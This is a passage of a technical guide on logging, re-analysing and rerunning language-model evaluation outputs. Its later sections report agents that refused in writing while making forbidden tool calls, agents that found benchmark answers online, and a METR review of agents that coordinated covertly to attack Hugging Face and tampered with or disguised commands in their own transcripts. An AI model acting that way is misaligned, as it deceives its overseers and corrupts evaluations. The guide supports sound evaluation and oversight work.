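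Integrity checks cannot show that a log is complete. Suppose a researcher asks for 20 draws on a policy and logs only the five that support a favoured conclusion. The log will still pass every check. Recording the planned number of draws before the run makes this harder, but doesn't stop someone from running the script elsewhere first. The provider's bill or request log is better evidence because the researcher does not control it. If the provider charged for 20 calls and the researcher's log contains five, the other 15 need an explanation.

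The logged times have a similar limitation. The script records the time of each call, but its clock may be wrong or someone may have set it back. A value lodged on 11 September proves that the records existed by that day, but not that the calls took place on the dates in the log.

### Deleting content from a permanent log

Suppose the group starts a second project, in which a model reads warning letters that employers sent to their staff. One employee withdraws from the study and asks the group to delete her letter. The chain value depends on a resolved prompt that contains the letter, so if the group removes the text, nobody can recompute the value. The verifier could continue from the next record, but an outsider could not tell this deletion from an attempt to hide an inconvenient result.

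One solution is to *chain digests and keep the content elsewhere*. The log contains an identifier, a date and the digest of the content, while the letter, the prompt and the model's response go into a separate store. When the group deletes the content, the digest stays in the log and the chain still passes verification. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a similar separation, in which the main log holds hashes, redacted summaries and pointers to fuller logs that have stricter access rules.

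To stop outsiders from testing guesses against the remaining digest, the group can add a long random value, called a *salt*, to each piece of content before hashing it. It stores the salt with the content and deletes both together. Without the salt, even someone with a copy of the letter cannot match it to the digest.

This method works only if the log itself contains no personal information, including in identifiers such as "warning-letter-jane-smith". The group also has to find every copy of the content, including those in backups, spreadsheets and the raw files that the client library saved.

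The alternative is to *encrypt the content and destroy the key*. The group gives each employee a separate encryption key and chains the encrypted text. To delete one employee's data, it destroys that employee's key. The encrypted text stays in the log, so the chain still passes its check, but nobody can read the text there or in copies on old backup disks that the group cannot easily edit. The group can do this because it holds the keys, whereas the provider holds the keys to encrypted reasoning blocks.

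If a study of 400 employees uses one key for the whole project, destroying that key to delete one person's data deletes everyone's. Keeping the other 399 employees' records would mean encrypting them again under a new key, which would change the encrypted text and break the chain. Giving each person a separate 32-byte key avoids this and takes up less than 13 kilobytes in total. A letter about two employees still needs a rule, because it might have to become unreadable when either person's key is destroyed.

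Deleting records by destroying their encryption key carries risks. The data is still readable if anyone has kept a copy of the key, and analysts may have saved decrypted copies. Someone might also break the encryption decades later, while the log still exists. If the group loses a key by accident, it permanently loses the data. Before designing the store, the group should settle the legal question of whether a regulator accepts key destruction as deletion.

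For a small project, content stored separately is usually easier to manage, because the staff can see which files they have deleted. Encryption is more useful when there are many backups or when outside archives hold copies, and a project can use both methods.

In either case, the group should record the date of the deletion, the person responsible and a general reason, such as "participant withdrew", so that later readers can understand the gap. If a published result included the employee's letter, nobody can fully re-analyse that result after the deletion, and the group should note how many records are missing.

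### What published logs can expose

Publishing logs lets other people check the readings, but it also creates copies that the group cannot delete. Removing names from only the document field can leave personal data elsewhere in the log. The model's answer may quote a name, the reasoning summary may repeat a medical detail, and an error message may contain part of the prompt.

Baltes and colleagues require researchers to anonymize personal identifiers in the logs they publish, replace proprietary code with placeholders, and clearly mark the changed passages. If researchers cannot publish a complete log, they should provide anonymized or representative examples. Studies of how people use AI tools must at least summarize the prompts and responses.

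Redactions should be marked, both for honesty and because they may affect reruns. If the published prompt has "[PERSON 1]" where the original had a name, another team can't send the original request, and a different answer may be due to the placeholder. The group should therefore keep the original under restricted access for as long as it is allowed to, and publish the redacted version as a separate file.

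A redacted record also has a different digest, so a reader can't check it against the original chain. The group can reduce this problem by hashing each field separately, with its own salt, and chaining the list of digests. It can then publish the label, its salt and the full list of digests, but withhold the letter. A reader can confirm that the label is the one in the log without learning what the letter contains.

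Posting *copyrighted documents* online does not necessarily give others permission to republish them. In the policy project, each resolved prompt contains a whole policy, so publishing all 10,400 prompts would republish every version of every policy. Unless the group has permission or a legal exception applies, it can publish the prompt template and each policy's address, download date and digest. If a company has since removed its policy, the group may need to offer access on request. The group should also check the model's outputs for long quotations from the policies.

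*Test questions* become less useful once they are public. Developers may collect the published log as training data, and a later model may then answer from memory and score higher without being better at the task. Baltes and colleagues recommend holding back some questions and placing a *canary string*, a unique marker that people can search for later, in the material. If a model reproduces the marker, its training data probably included the test. But the marker doesn't prevent a developer from using the material, and its absence from a model's output doesn't prove that the model never saw the questions. A log that contains held-back questions must stay private, even if the rest of the evaluation is public. If the evaluation used a hosted model, the provider will still have received those questions.

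People who download a log also take a risk. In Inspect, retrying or rescoring a log can run code that the log names, so UK AISI advises doing this only with logs from a trusted source. Reading a log does not run that code. An intact hash chain does not show that a log is safe, because an attacker can build a valid chain around a harmful file.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (Annex III). They also include AI built into certain products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery.

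The Act's terms have slightly different meanings from everyday usage. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A bank that builds a credit-scoring tool on another company's model could be both, and the company that hosts the model might be neither.

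| Article | Whom it concerns | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers of high-risk systems, through the system's design | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months |

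Article 19 of the Act, as published online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Other laws, especially those on personal data, can set a different period. The six-month figure given here for Article 26 comes from the website agentliability-eu.pages.dev, so deployers should confirm their exact duties in the Act itself.

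None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk systems under Annex I is now 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, explains that technical standards and national arrangements for enforcing the Act were late, which made compliance harder than expected.

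The Omnibus leaves the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. But for high-risk systems linked to regulated products, a new rule lets the European Commission limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where other product laws already give equivalent protection (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones.

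A log that meets these duties may not be replayable, because *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, does not require every system to store its complete prompts and outputs. It mostly describes what the logs must help people do, such as identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum contents, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification.

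A replayable record may also be insufficient. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and a high-risk system make decisions together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which such logs do not capture. This is an interpretation of the law, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

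Most research logs fall outside all three articles. The policy project, for example, uses a model to describe public documents, and nobody uses its labels to hire staff, grade students or approve loans. That could change if an employer used the same script to screen job applications, since employment is one of the areas in Annex III.

Data-protection law applies to research logs that contain personal data, whether or not the AI Act does. A group that stores employees' letters therefore needs a reason to keep them and a date for reviewing or deleting them.

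## Re-analysing stored outputs

In week 40, someone in the policy group notices that one company has five yes answers, although its policy mentions only its own audit department. In the stored outputs, each of the five reads "Yes, but only internally." In September the group had found that its parser wrongly rejected the answer "Yes, but only every third year", so a programmer changed the parser to accept anything that begins with "yes". It now accepts these five answers by mistake. The group can count such errors in the week's 200 records without calling the model.

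### The procedure on one week's records

The group starts by checking the file against the manifest. The file should contain 200 records, each of a different draw, and its digest should match the one in the manifest. If records are missing or damaged, the group has to deal with that before looking at any labels.

Next, the group runs the original parser, version 1.3, on the stored outputs and compares the results with the stored labels, which are 61 yes and 139 no. The labels have to match record by record, because two opposite errors would leave the totals unchanged. A mismatch may mean that someone edited the parser without changing its version number, or that a newer software library handles punctuation differently. The group should find the cause before testing a new parser, or the comparison would mix two changes.

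The group then changes one thing. Parser 1.4 accepts only a bare "yes" or "no" and marks every longer answer "review". If the group also dropped refusals at this point, it could not tell which change had moved the result. A few lines of Python list every label that moved:

```python
for record in records:
    text = record["response"]["raw_output"]
    old = parser_1_3(text)
    assert old == record["reading"]["label"]
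    new = parser_1_4(text)
    if new != old:
        print(record["record_id"], old, new, text)
```

The list has 16 entries, few enough to read in full. For a list of 1,600, the group would draw a random sample. The reader needs the policy's text but should not see the old label, which could influence the judgement.

| Stored output | Records | Parser 1.3 | Parser 1.4 | After reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
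| "Yes." | 48 | yes | yes | |
| "No." | 136 | no | no | |
| "Yes, but only internally." | 9 | yes | review | no |
| "Yes, but only every third year." | 4 | yes | review | yes |
| "No, although it may invite outside experts." | 3 | no | review | no |

The number of yes answers falls from 61 to 52, or from 30.5% to 26% of the draws. All nine lost answers come from two policies, which both lose their yes majority, so the number of companies with a commitment falls from 12 to 10. The group saves the new labels as corrections and leaves the original records unchanged.

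The other 184 outputs are single words, which neither parser could misread. With longer answers, both parsers can make the same mistake, which a list of differences won't show. The group should then also check a random sample of the unchanged labels. Finding no errors in a sample of 20 would be reassuring but not conclusive, since the error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

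A scoring rule can determine what a study appears to show. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, and published their prompts and all the responses. Some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. People also quoted a 95.2% drop on one task, which tercmd's blog post *GPT-4 Isn't 95.2% Worse Now* called unfair.

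The task was to say whether a number is prime. In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, noticed this and tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always called these prime, and the June version almost always called them composite. They argue that most of the apparent decline was a change in the model's default guess.

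The revised study added 500 composite numbers of its own to the 500 primes. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1% by June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The paper reports that GPT-4 answered "composite" in 99.7% of cases in June, but the two parts of its published breakdown, 49.9% correct and 48.8% incorrect, add up to 98.7%, and only that total fits the stated accuracy. The June version was therefore right about 499 of the 500 composites and 12 of the 500 primes. The same answers give an accuracy of 2.4% on primes alone, 99.8% on composites alone and 51.1% on the mixture.

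The March figures qualify the criticism too. With 840 correct answers out of 1,000, the March version must have recognized at least 340 of the 500 composites, so it was not simply guessing "prime" on this test. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded composites with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Only about 5% of the composites in that range have no factor below 30, and more than half are even. In the stored responses, the March version correctly identified 16450 as composite because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5. In March, GPT-4 could apparently recognize composites with small factors but not those without.

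By June the model no longer distinguished primes from composites with this prompt. The responses suggest this was because it had stopped writing out its reasoning, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. Its answers averaged 638.3 characters in March and 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]". When the team removed the instruction to reason, accuracy was 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, so most of the March advantage depended on the written steps.

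Researchers disagree about how much of that reasoning was real. Chen and colleagues read eight randomly chosen March responses and found the logic mostly sound and seven of the conclusions correct. Both teams discuss the response for 19997, which lists the possible factors and then states that none divides the number. Chen and colleagues consider these correct reasoning steps. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the model never carried out the divisions, though they concede that the line between checking and pretending to check is unclear. Both teams worked from the same stored text, so better records would not settle this disagreement.

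On the code task, the scoring rule had an even larger effect. The models had to solve 50 easy programming problems and return "the code only". The first version of the study counted the answers that ran exactly as returned. In June, GPT-4 had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which made the whole text invalid as a program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the team had not evaluated whether the code was correct. The revised study reports the results before and after removing the extra text:

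| GPT-4, 50 problems | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests as returned | 26 (52%) | 5 (10%) |
| Passed after removal of other text | 26 (52%) | 35 (70%) |

The first row matters to a company whose software runs the model's output unedited, because that software would have broken. The second row is better evidence of the model's programming ability, which had improved on these problems.

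A similar rule affects the revised paper's claim that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. On one test, the model had to answer yes or no in square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalized the first letter. Case-insensitive scoring might have shown little change.

The study's main conclusion, that a model service can behave very differently after a few months, still holds. In an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, while running the same snapshot twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. Ordinary variation between runs is too small to explain that difference. The broader claim that GPT-4 had become less capable does not follow. Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. In slides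 from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said there was no evidence of lost capability, but that users might need slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability. The stored outputs can't confirm that different prompts would work, because nobody had sent those prompts.

### How far a scoring rule can move a result

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) applied different published scoring rules to the same stored outputs, submissions and agent runs. The effects ranged from negligible to large enough to reverse a ranking.

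| Test | What changed in the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) and GPQA (science questions) | The program that runs the test or extracts the answer | 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points |
| BrowseComp (web research) | A fixed rule or a model as judge | 4.17 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Missing answers counted as failures or left out | One system's lead shrinks from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
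| τ-bench (customer service) | The final state of the database or the sequence of actions | 16.9 points; GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet change places |
| MLE-Bench (data science contests) | Better than the median entrant or a gold medal | Pass rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% |

The SWE-bench difference comes from missing answers. One system returned nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks and the other for only four, so excluding those tasks raised the first system's score much more. Agent scores changed most because there are more choices about what to count in a long run. The team deliberately looked for tests with at least two existing scoring rules, so these cases show that the choice of rule can change results, but they are weak evidence of how often it does.

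Several scoring rules may be reasonable, so an analyst can report which conclusions hold under all of them. In the experiment on user memories and news sources, Hagar scored the same 3,000 answers by their first citation, their first three citations and all their citations. A memory that named a favourite publisher had a clear effect under each rule. A memory about distrust of the media raised the citation of articles with false or conspiratorial claims by 6.3 percentage points, but he could detect this only when he counted every citation.

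### Finding what the score left out

Researchers can also use stored outputs to answer questions that the original team did not ask. A safety test called GAP recorded both what agents wrote and which tools they used. Among the 4,855 cases with a safe written answer, Masters and colleagues found 1,002 (20.6%) in which the agent had made a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those, the agent had refused the harmful request in writing. Anyone who had kept only the written answers would have counted all 1,002 cases as safe.

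Narayanan and Kapoor later helped build a large archive that can be re-analysed in this way. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and published all the logs. They used Docent, Transluce's analysis system, to search 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks for behaviour such as violating instructions, making failed tool calls and taking shortcuts. In eight cases an agent found the benchmark's answers online. On two of the benchmarks, agents violated an explicit instruction in over 60% of the failed tasks.

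The logs also revealed faults in the tests. In one benchmark, agents were supposed to leave the answer blank if they could not find the information, but the *scaffold* (the prompts and software around the model) instructed them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the benchmark scored as a wrong answer. An analyst can fix this by rescoring the outputs.

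Another fault affected the results on TAU-bench Airline, a customer service test. The examples in one scaffold's prompt included real test questions, which the team discovered only after paying for the runs. The team could not determine by rescoring the outputs how the agents would have done without those examples, so it excluded the scaffold's results.

With enough models, a statistical check can identify individual questions that deserve a closer look. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents *OpenEval*, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. The paper calculates each question's *discrimination*, which is the correlation, across models, between the score on that question and the total score on all the others. Strong models succeed more often than weak ones on a good question, so the correlation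 is positive. A value near zero or below suggests a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or a question that tests something different from the others.

The team applied this check to 567 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU, with 66 models. One question had a discrimination of 0.84. Two others had values that were near zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on those two questions. The calculation can't show which fault is responsible, so someone still has to read the question.

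A second analysis looked at simple logic puzzles in which the model has to work out which animal another animal fears, and grouped the puzzles that the same models tended to get right. The groups followed the correct answer. All 240 puzzles with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 329 in another had the answer "wolf". The test was meant to measure deduction, but the models differed partly in their tendency to name certain animals, which can't be seen from the average score.

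### Grading with a second model

The policy group will collect about 832 long answers a year at 16 a week. It could ask a second model to grade them, with a prompt such as "Does this answer state that the company commits to an audit by someone outside it? Reply yes, no or unclear." The grader should receive the policy and the answer, but not the old label.

Each grade is the grader's interpretation, so researchers also need to record the grader's prompt, output and version. Otherwise a change in the grader could look like a change in the companies' policies. The record should also distinguish a failure to grade from a low grade. Masters and colleagues found that the software OpenAI Evals turns some invalid replies from a judging model into fixed scores, and that another program, Verifiers, gives a score of zero when its scoring code crashes.

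A grader makes mistakes even when it runs normally. On BrowseComp, four graders disagreed about 274 of 5,064 stored answers. To estimate its own grader's errors, the policy group has a person label 200 of the 832 answers, chosen at random, without seeing the grades:

| | Grader: yes | Grader: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: yes | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Person: no | 21 | 119 | 140 |
| Total | 75 | 125 | 200 |

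The grader finds 90% of the true yes answers and wrongly accepts 15% of the others. Suppose it marks 333 of the 832 answers, or 40%, as yes. If *t* is the true share, then

0.40 = 0.90*t* + 0.15(1 − *t*)

which gives *t* = 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. The real number of yes answers is therefore closer to 280 than to 333. This estimate has its own uncertainty. With only 60 true yes answers in the sample, the grader's success rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%, and the person's labels may contain errors too. A second person should label some of the same answers.

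The sample must include answers that the grader marked "no". Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged, which shows how many of the flags were right. In the policy example, the same check would show that 54 of the 75 yes grades were correct, but not that the grader missed six yes answers.

The grader's error rates can also change with the material. If the original model starts to write longer answers in March and the grader then wrongly accepts 25% of the negative ones instead of 15%, the measured share of yes answers will rise from 40% to about 47% while the true share stays at one third. The group therefore needs a hand-labelled sample from each period it compares. The correction applies only to totals, so if a company disputes its own label, someone has to read the answer.

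### METR's review of the Hugging Face records

Reviewers sometimes have to rely on models because there is too much to read. In July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to work separately on a hacking test found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

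They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and a message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. They used roughly $400,000 worth of model calls, which OpenAI provided for free. They warn that they had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents".

Their results depended on the definition of the classifier's target. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered other ways of deceiving the scorer. The classifiers also missed known cases. They found 96 transcripts in which an agent had disguised a command or its output, but not the transcript of the agent that started the message board. METR therefore expects the true number to be somewhat higher.

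The disguised commands meant that a transcript could misrepresent what an agent had run. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden program had replaced the command. The cases the reviewers noticed were small tests, but they could not rule out larger ones that were harder to detect. Some activity was also missing from the transcripts. METR had pointed out gaps in the data after earlier visits, and OpenAI responded with a fuller set, which led the reviewers to revise their report substantially.

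This material let them reconstruct the order of events, how the agents worked together and the reasons the agents wrote down for joining the attack. They did not assess how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which were outside the agreed scope. They had no access to the main model involved, so they could not test whether it would have acted differently under other instructions.

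### Questions never asked and calls never logged

Re-analysis is limited to what the model received and returned. Suppose the policy group wants to know which companies promise to publish their audit results. Its 10,400 outputs answer a different question, and a parser can't get the new answer from a stored "yes". The group can still use the stored policies, but someone has to read them or send them to a model with a new prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor faced the same limit with prime numbers, because the published responses included none about composite numbers for them to rescore.

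Large archives have similar gaps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) re-analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data after it had grown to 29,923 runs with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were missing because agent runs are expensive. Statistical methods can only partly separate a model's effect from its scaffold's when the two have mostly been tested together.

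A stored run also cannot show what an agent would have done after the point where it stopped. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the March version of GPT-4 found the right answer to a question about two politicians, but the agent software expected a different format and stopped with an error. A better parser can recover that answer from the stored output. If the same error had stopped an agent halfway through its search, a parser could not recover the remaining steps, because the agent would never have taken them.

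Failed calls are especially easy to lose. Masters and colleagues examined 50 widely used code repositories for training and evaluating models and found that none reported the number of failed, broken or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped failures without any visible count.

If the group knows how many calls it planned, it can at least calculate how far the missing records could shift the result. Suppose 15 of the 200 calls planned for a week left no record, and the other 185 include 52 yes answers. The share of yes answers in the surviving records is 28.1%. Across all 200 calls, it would be 26% if every missing answer were no and 33.5% if every one were yes.

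## Running the model again and comparing the results

A company objects to its reading from week 37, when all five draws answered yes. The group sends the stored resolved prompt to the same snapshot five more times, with the same policy and settings, and gets three yes answers and two no. Some variation is normal at the script's temperature of 1. But even at temperature zero, identical requests can produce different text, because the model's calculations can vary slightly between runs.

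### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store fractions as *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so a total can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 comes to 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a test with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

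To score a candidate for the next token, a language model adds up thousands of products. A GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, divides this work among many cores. The lab argues that the routines that generate text normally add their numbers in a fixed order, so the unpredictable order in which cores finish is rarely why the texts vary, although this is a popular explanation. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

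The order of addition depends on the size of the *batch*, the set of requests that a server processes together. If the batch is large, each core can calculate whole sums. If it is small, some cores would have nothing to do, so the software may split a sum among several cores and then add their partial results. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user cannot see or control.

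Splitting a prompt can have the same effect. Suppose a server processes text in blocks of 32 tokens and has saved its computation for the first 80 tokens of a 128-token prompt. It needs three blocks for those 80 tokens and two for the other 48, but would need only four for all 128 together, so the sums are grouped differently. This may be why Verma's outputs changed when he switched on a feature that reuses earlier computation.

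Sending one request at a time does not always make the output repeatable. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same question repeatedly on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, with no other requests in the batch. The model's answers varied until the researchers switched off a routine from NVIDIA's cuDNN library.

### From a rounding error to a different text

A candidate token's score is its *logit*, and at temperature zero the program picks the token with the highest logit. In the H100 test, the texts split at the 280th step, where one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5 and two tokens swapped ranks. The team used BF16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values of this size are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step was enough to swap them. The model then continued from a different token, and the rest of the text diverged.

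A change this small matters only if two tokens are almost tied. With two candidates, the probability of the first is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₂))

where z₁ and z₂ are the logits. If the tokens are tied at 50%, raising z₁ by 0.125 raises p to 53.1%. If the first token already has 99%, the same change raises it only to 99.1%.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in four open-weight models on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei processor. They ran each question 50 times in batches with different sets of other questions and recorded the token probabilities. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The variation grew with batch size but was similar across models and processors.

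They conclude that these shifts can also affect text at temperatures above zero. For a one-word label, though, a shift from 50% to 53% is small compared with the effect of the random draw, and five draws are too few to detect it. Long reasoning traces are more vulnerable because they contain more places where two tokens are nearly tied.

Thinking Machines Lab measured how far such differences can spread. It gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". The next words were "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. The 992 must have later split into at least 72 versions, since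 the other eight can account for at most eight of the 80 texts.

A parser that extracted the year of birth would have returned 1918 every time. The experiment used only one prompt, so it does not show how often a label would change. Qi and colleagues give an example where the difference did matter. Of 188 requests that asked a model to choose and call a function, two produced a different call when the team changed the shape of the batch.

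### Deterministic serving and its cost

The lab solved this by rewriting the *kernels*, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, so that they add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This property is called *batch invariance*. For example, an ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 values into four parts of 250 when the server is quiet and into fewer, larger parts when it is busy. The new kernel always divides them into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

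The fixed order makes the server slower. In a separate speed test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the default version of vLLM, a widely used inference engine. It took 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the lab improved one kernel.

SGLang, another inference engine, added a deterministic mode based on these kernels later that month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests with 50 trials each. The normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs in a test, while the deterministic mode produced only one in every test. The deterministic mode was 34.35% slower on average with two of the three attention backends, which are alternative versions of one part of the calculation. LMSYS compares this with the 61.5% slowdown in the earlier speed test (42 seconds against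 26), but the two tests used different workloads, so the software may not explain the whole gap.

BlockLock fixes the shape of the batch instead of changing the kernels. Each protected request gets a row of fixed width in a batch of fixed size, with padding to fill the gaps, so the GPU performs the additions for that request in the same order whichever requests are in the other rows. When the other requests changed, all pairs of runs gave the same text with BlockLock, compared with only 52.59% with ordinary batching.

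| | What it guarantees | Hardware | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Same text at any batch size, including at temperatures above zero if the seed is fixed | Tested on NVIDIA H100 and H200; one backend also runs on AMD | 34% on average |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | Same text at any batch size, on the same hardware and version of vLLM | Recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs | Over 100% in the tests by Qi and colleagues |
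| BlockLock | Same text and logits when other requests change, but only for one fixed batch size and installation, at temperature zero | Tested on NVIDIA A6000, A100 and H100 | About 5–7% on vLLM |
| Fu and colleagues' study | Nothing, since it only measures the variation | Tested on NVIDIA A100, A6000 and H200 and Huawei Ascend 910 | None |

The times come from different workloads, so they are only a rough guide. BlockLock's padding adds a lot of overhead when requests in a batch differ greatly in length, 43.5% in one group of requests. This could matter for policies that range from one page to fifty. Qi and colleagues have not yet tested BlockLock on *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only some of their parts. SGLang did not support these models at first, but its later documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, includes an example with one.

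These guarantees can change with the software. An earlier version of vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page listed an NVIDIA GPU of the H100 generation or newer as a requirement. The page now also covers older NVIDIA GPUs and AMD and Intel hardware, but still describes the feature as beta. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page guarantees matching results only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version, so a group that upgrades either may get different text even with batch invariance switched on.

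The group has to use deterministic serving when it makes the original reading. Turning it on only for a rerun makes the later runs agree with one another, but not necessarily with the original. For example, if an ordinary server produced one of 80 possible texts in September, a deterministic server in March may consistently produce a different one.

### What a seed controls

Above temperature zero, a rerun also has to repeat the random choices. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) illustrate how these choices work with four candidate tokens whose probabilities are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The program lays these probabilities side by side on a line from 0 to 1 and generates a number in that range. Any number from 0.3 up to 0.6 selects the third token. The seed determines the sequence of numbers, so with the same seed and identical probabilities, the program selects the same tokens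 in the same order.

If a rounding difference moves the boundary between the third and fourth tokens from 0.6 to 0.601, a random number of 0.6005 selects the third token instead of the fourth, even though the seed is the same. A seed also has no effect outside the model, so an agent that repeats a web search may find that the page has changed.

On a deterministic server, each repeated draw needs its own seed, and the record should include it. SGLang uses a seed of 42 unless the request contains another one. If the group ran its five draws in deterministic mode without setting seeds, it would get five copies of one answer, just as with a response cache. It could use seeds 42 to 46 instead. In a rerun, the old seeds help reproduce the old texts, but measuring how much the answers vary requires new ones.

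Setting a seed does not guarantee that a hosted model will produce the same output when run again. OpenAI may update its server configuration a few times a year, which changes the system fingerprint. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, warns in its documentation that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, especially in longer outputs.

The seed setting may also be disappearing. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that the newer Responses interface has no seed and that the older one marks it as deprecated. This isn't an official announcement, but OpenAI does note that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. The group should check that its chosen model accepts a seed before designing a study around one.

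### Rerunning an open-weight model

A group with its own copy of the model controls almost everything that affects the output. It can proceed as follows:

1. Check the weights against the recorded checksum, and install the recorded version of the engine on the same type of GPU.
2. Test whether this installation is deterministic. SGLang includes a program that sends one prompt 50 times in batches of different sizes and should report a single unique output.
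3. Send the stored resolved prompt and compare the number of input tokens with the number in the record. A different number means that the software is wrapping or splitting the text differently.
4. Run the old seeds first, then enough new ones to measure the variation.
5. Save each output as a new record that refers to the original.

The second step is worthwhile even on supported hardware. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a blog post by monishver11, describes a vLLM test that compares two ways of generating the same text in batch-invariant mode. The test passed on other GPUs but failed intermittently on NVIDIA's L4.

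If the texts differ at temperature zero, the analyst should find the first token where they differ and compare the probabilities of the two choices. Many engines can return probabilities for the leading candidates. If the two tokens were almost tied, rounding is a likely explanation. If the original token had a probability of 99% and the rerun chose another, rounding is unlikely, and the analyst should look for a wrong version of the weights, a different prompt or a changed setting. Fu and colleagues suggest also using these probabilities in advance, since a single run might show how sensitive a text is to rounding without many repeats.

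### Rerunning a hosted model

With a hosted model, the group can't choose the hardware, the engine or the batch. It should turn off its response cache, request the dated snapshot, and check the model name and any fingerprint in the response. If the provider has since changed a default that the original script relied on, and the group knows the old value, it should send that value with the request and record that it did.

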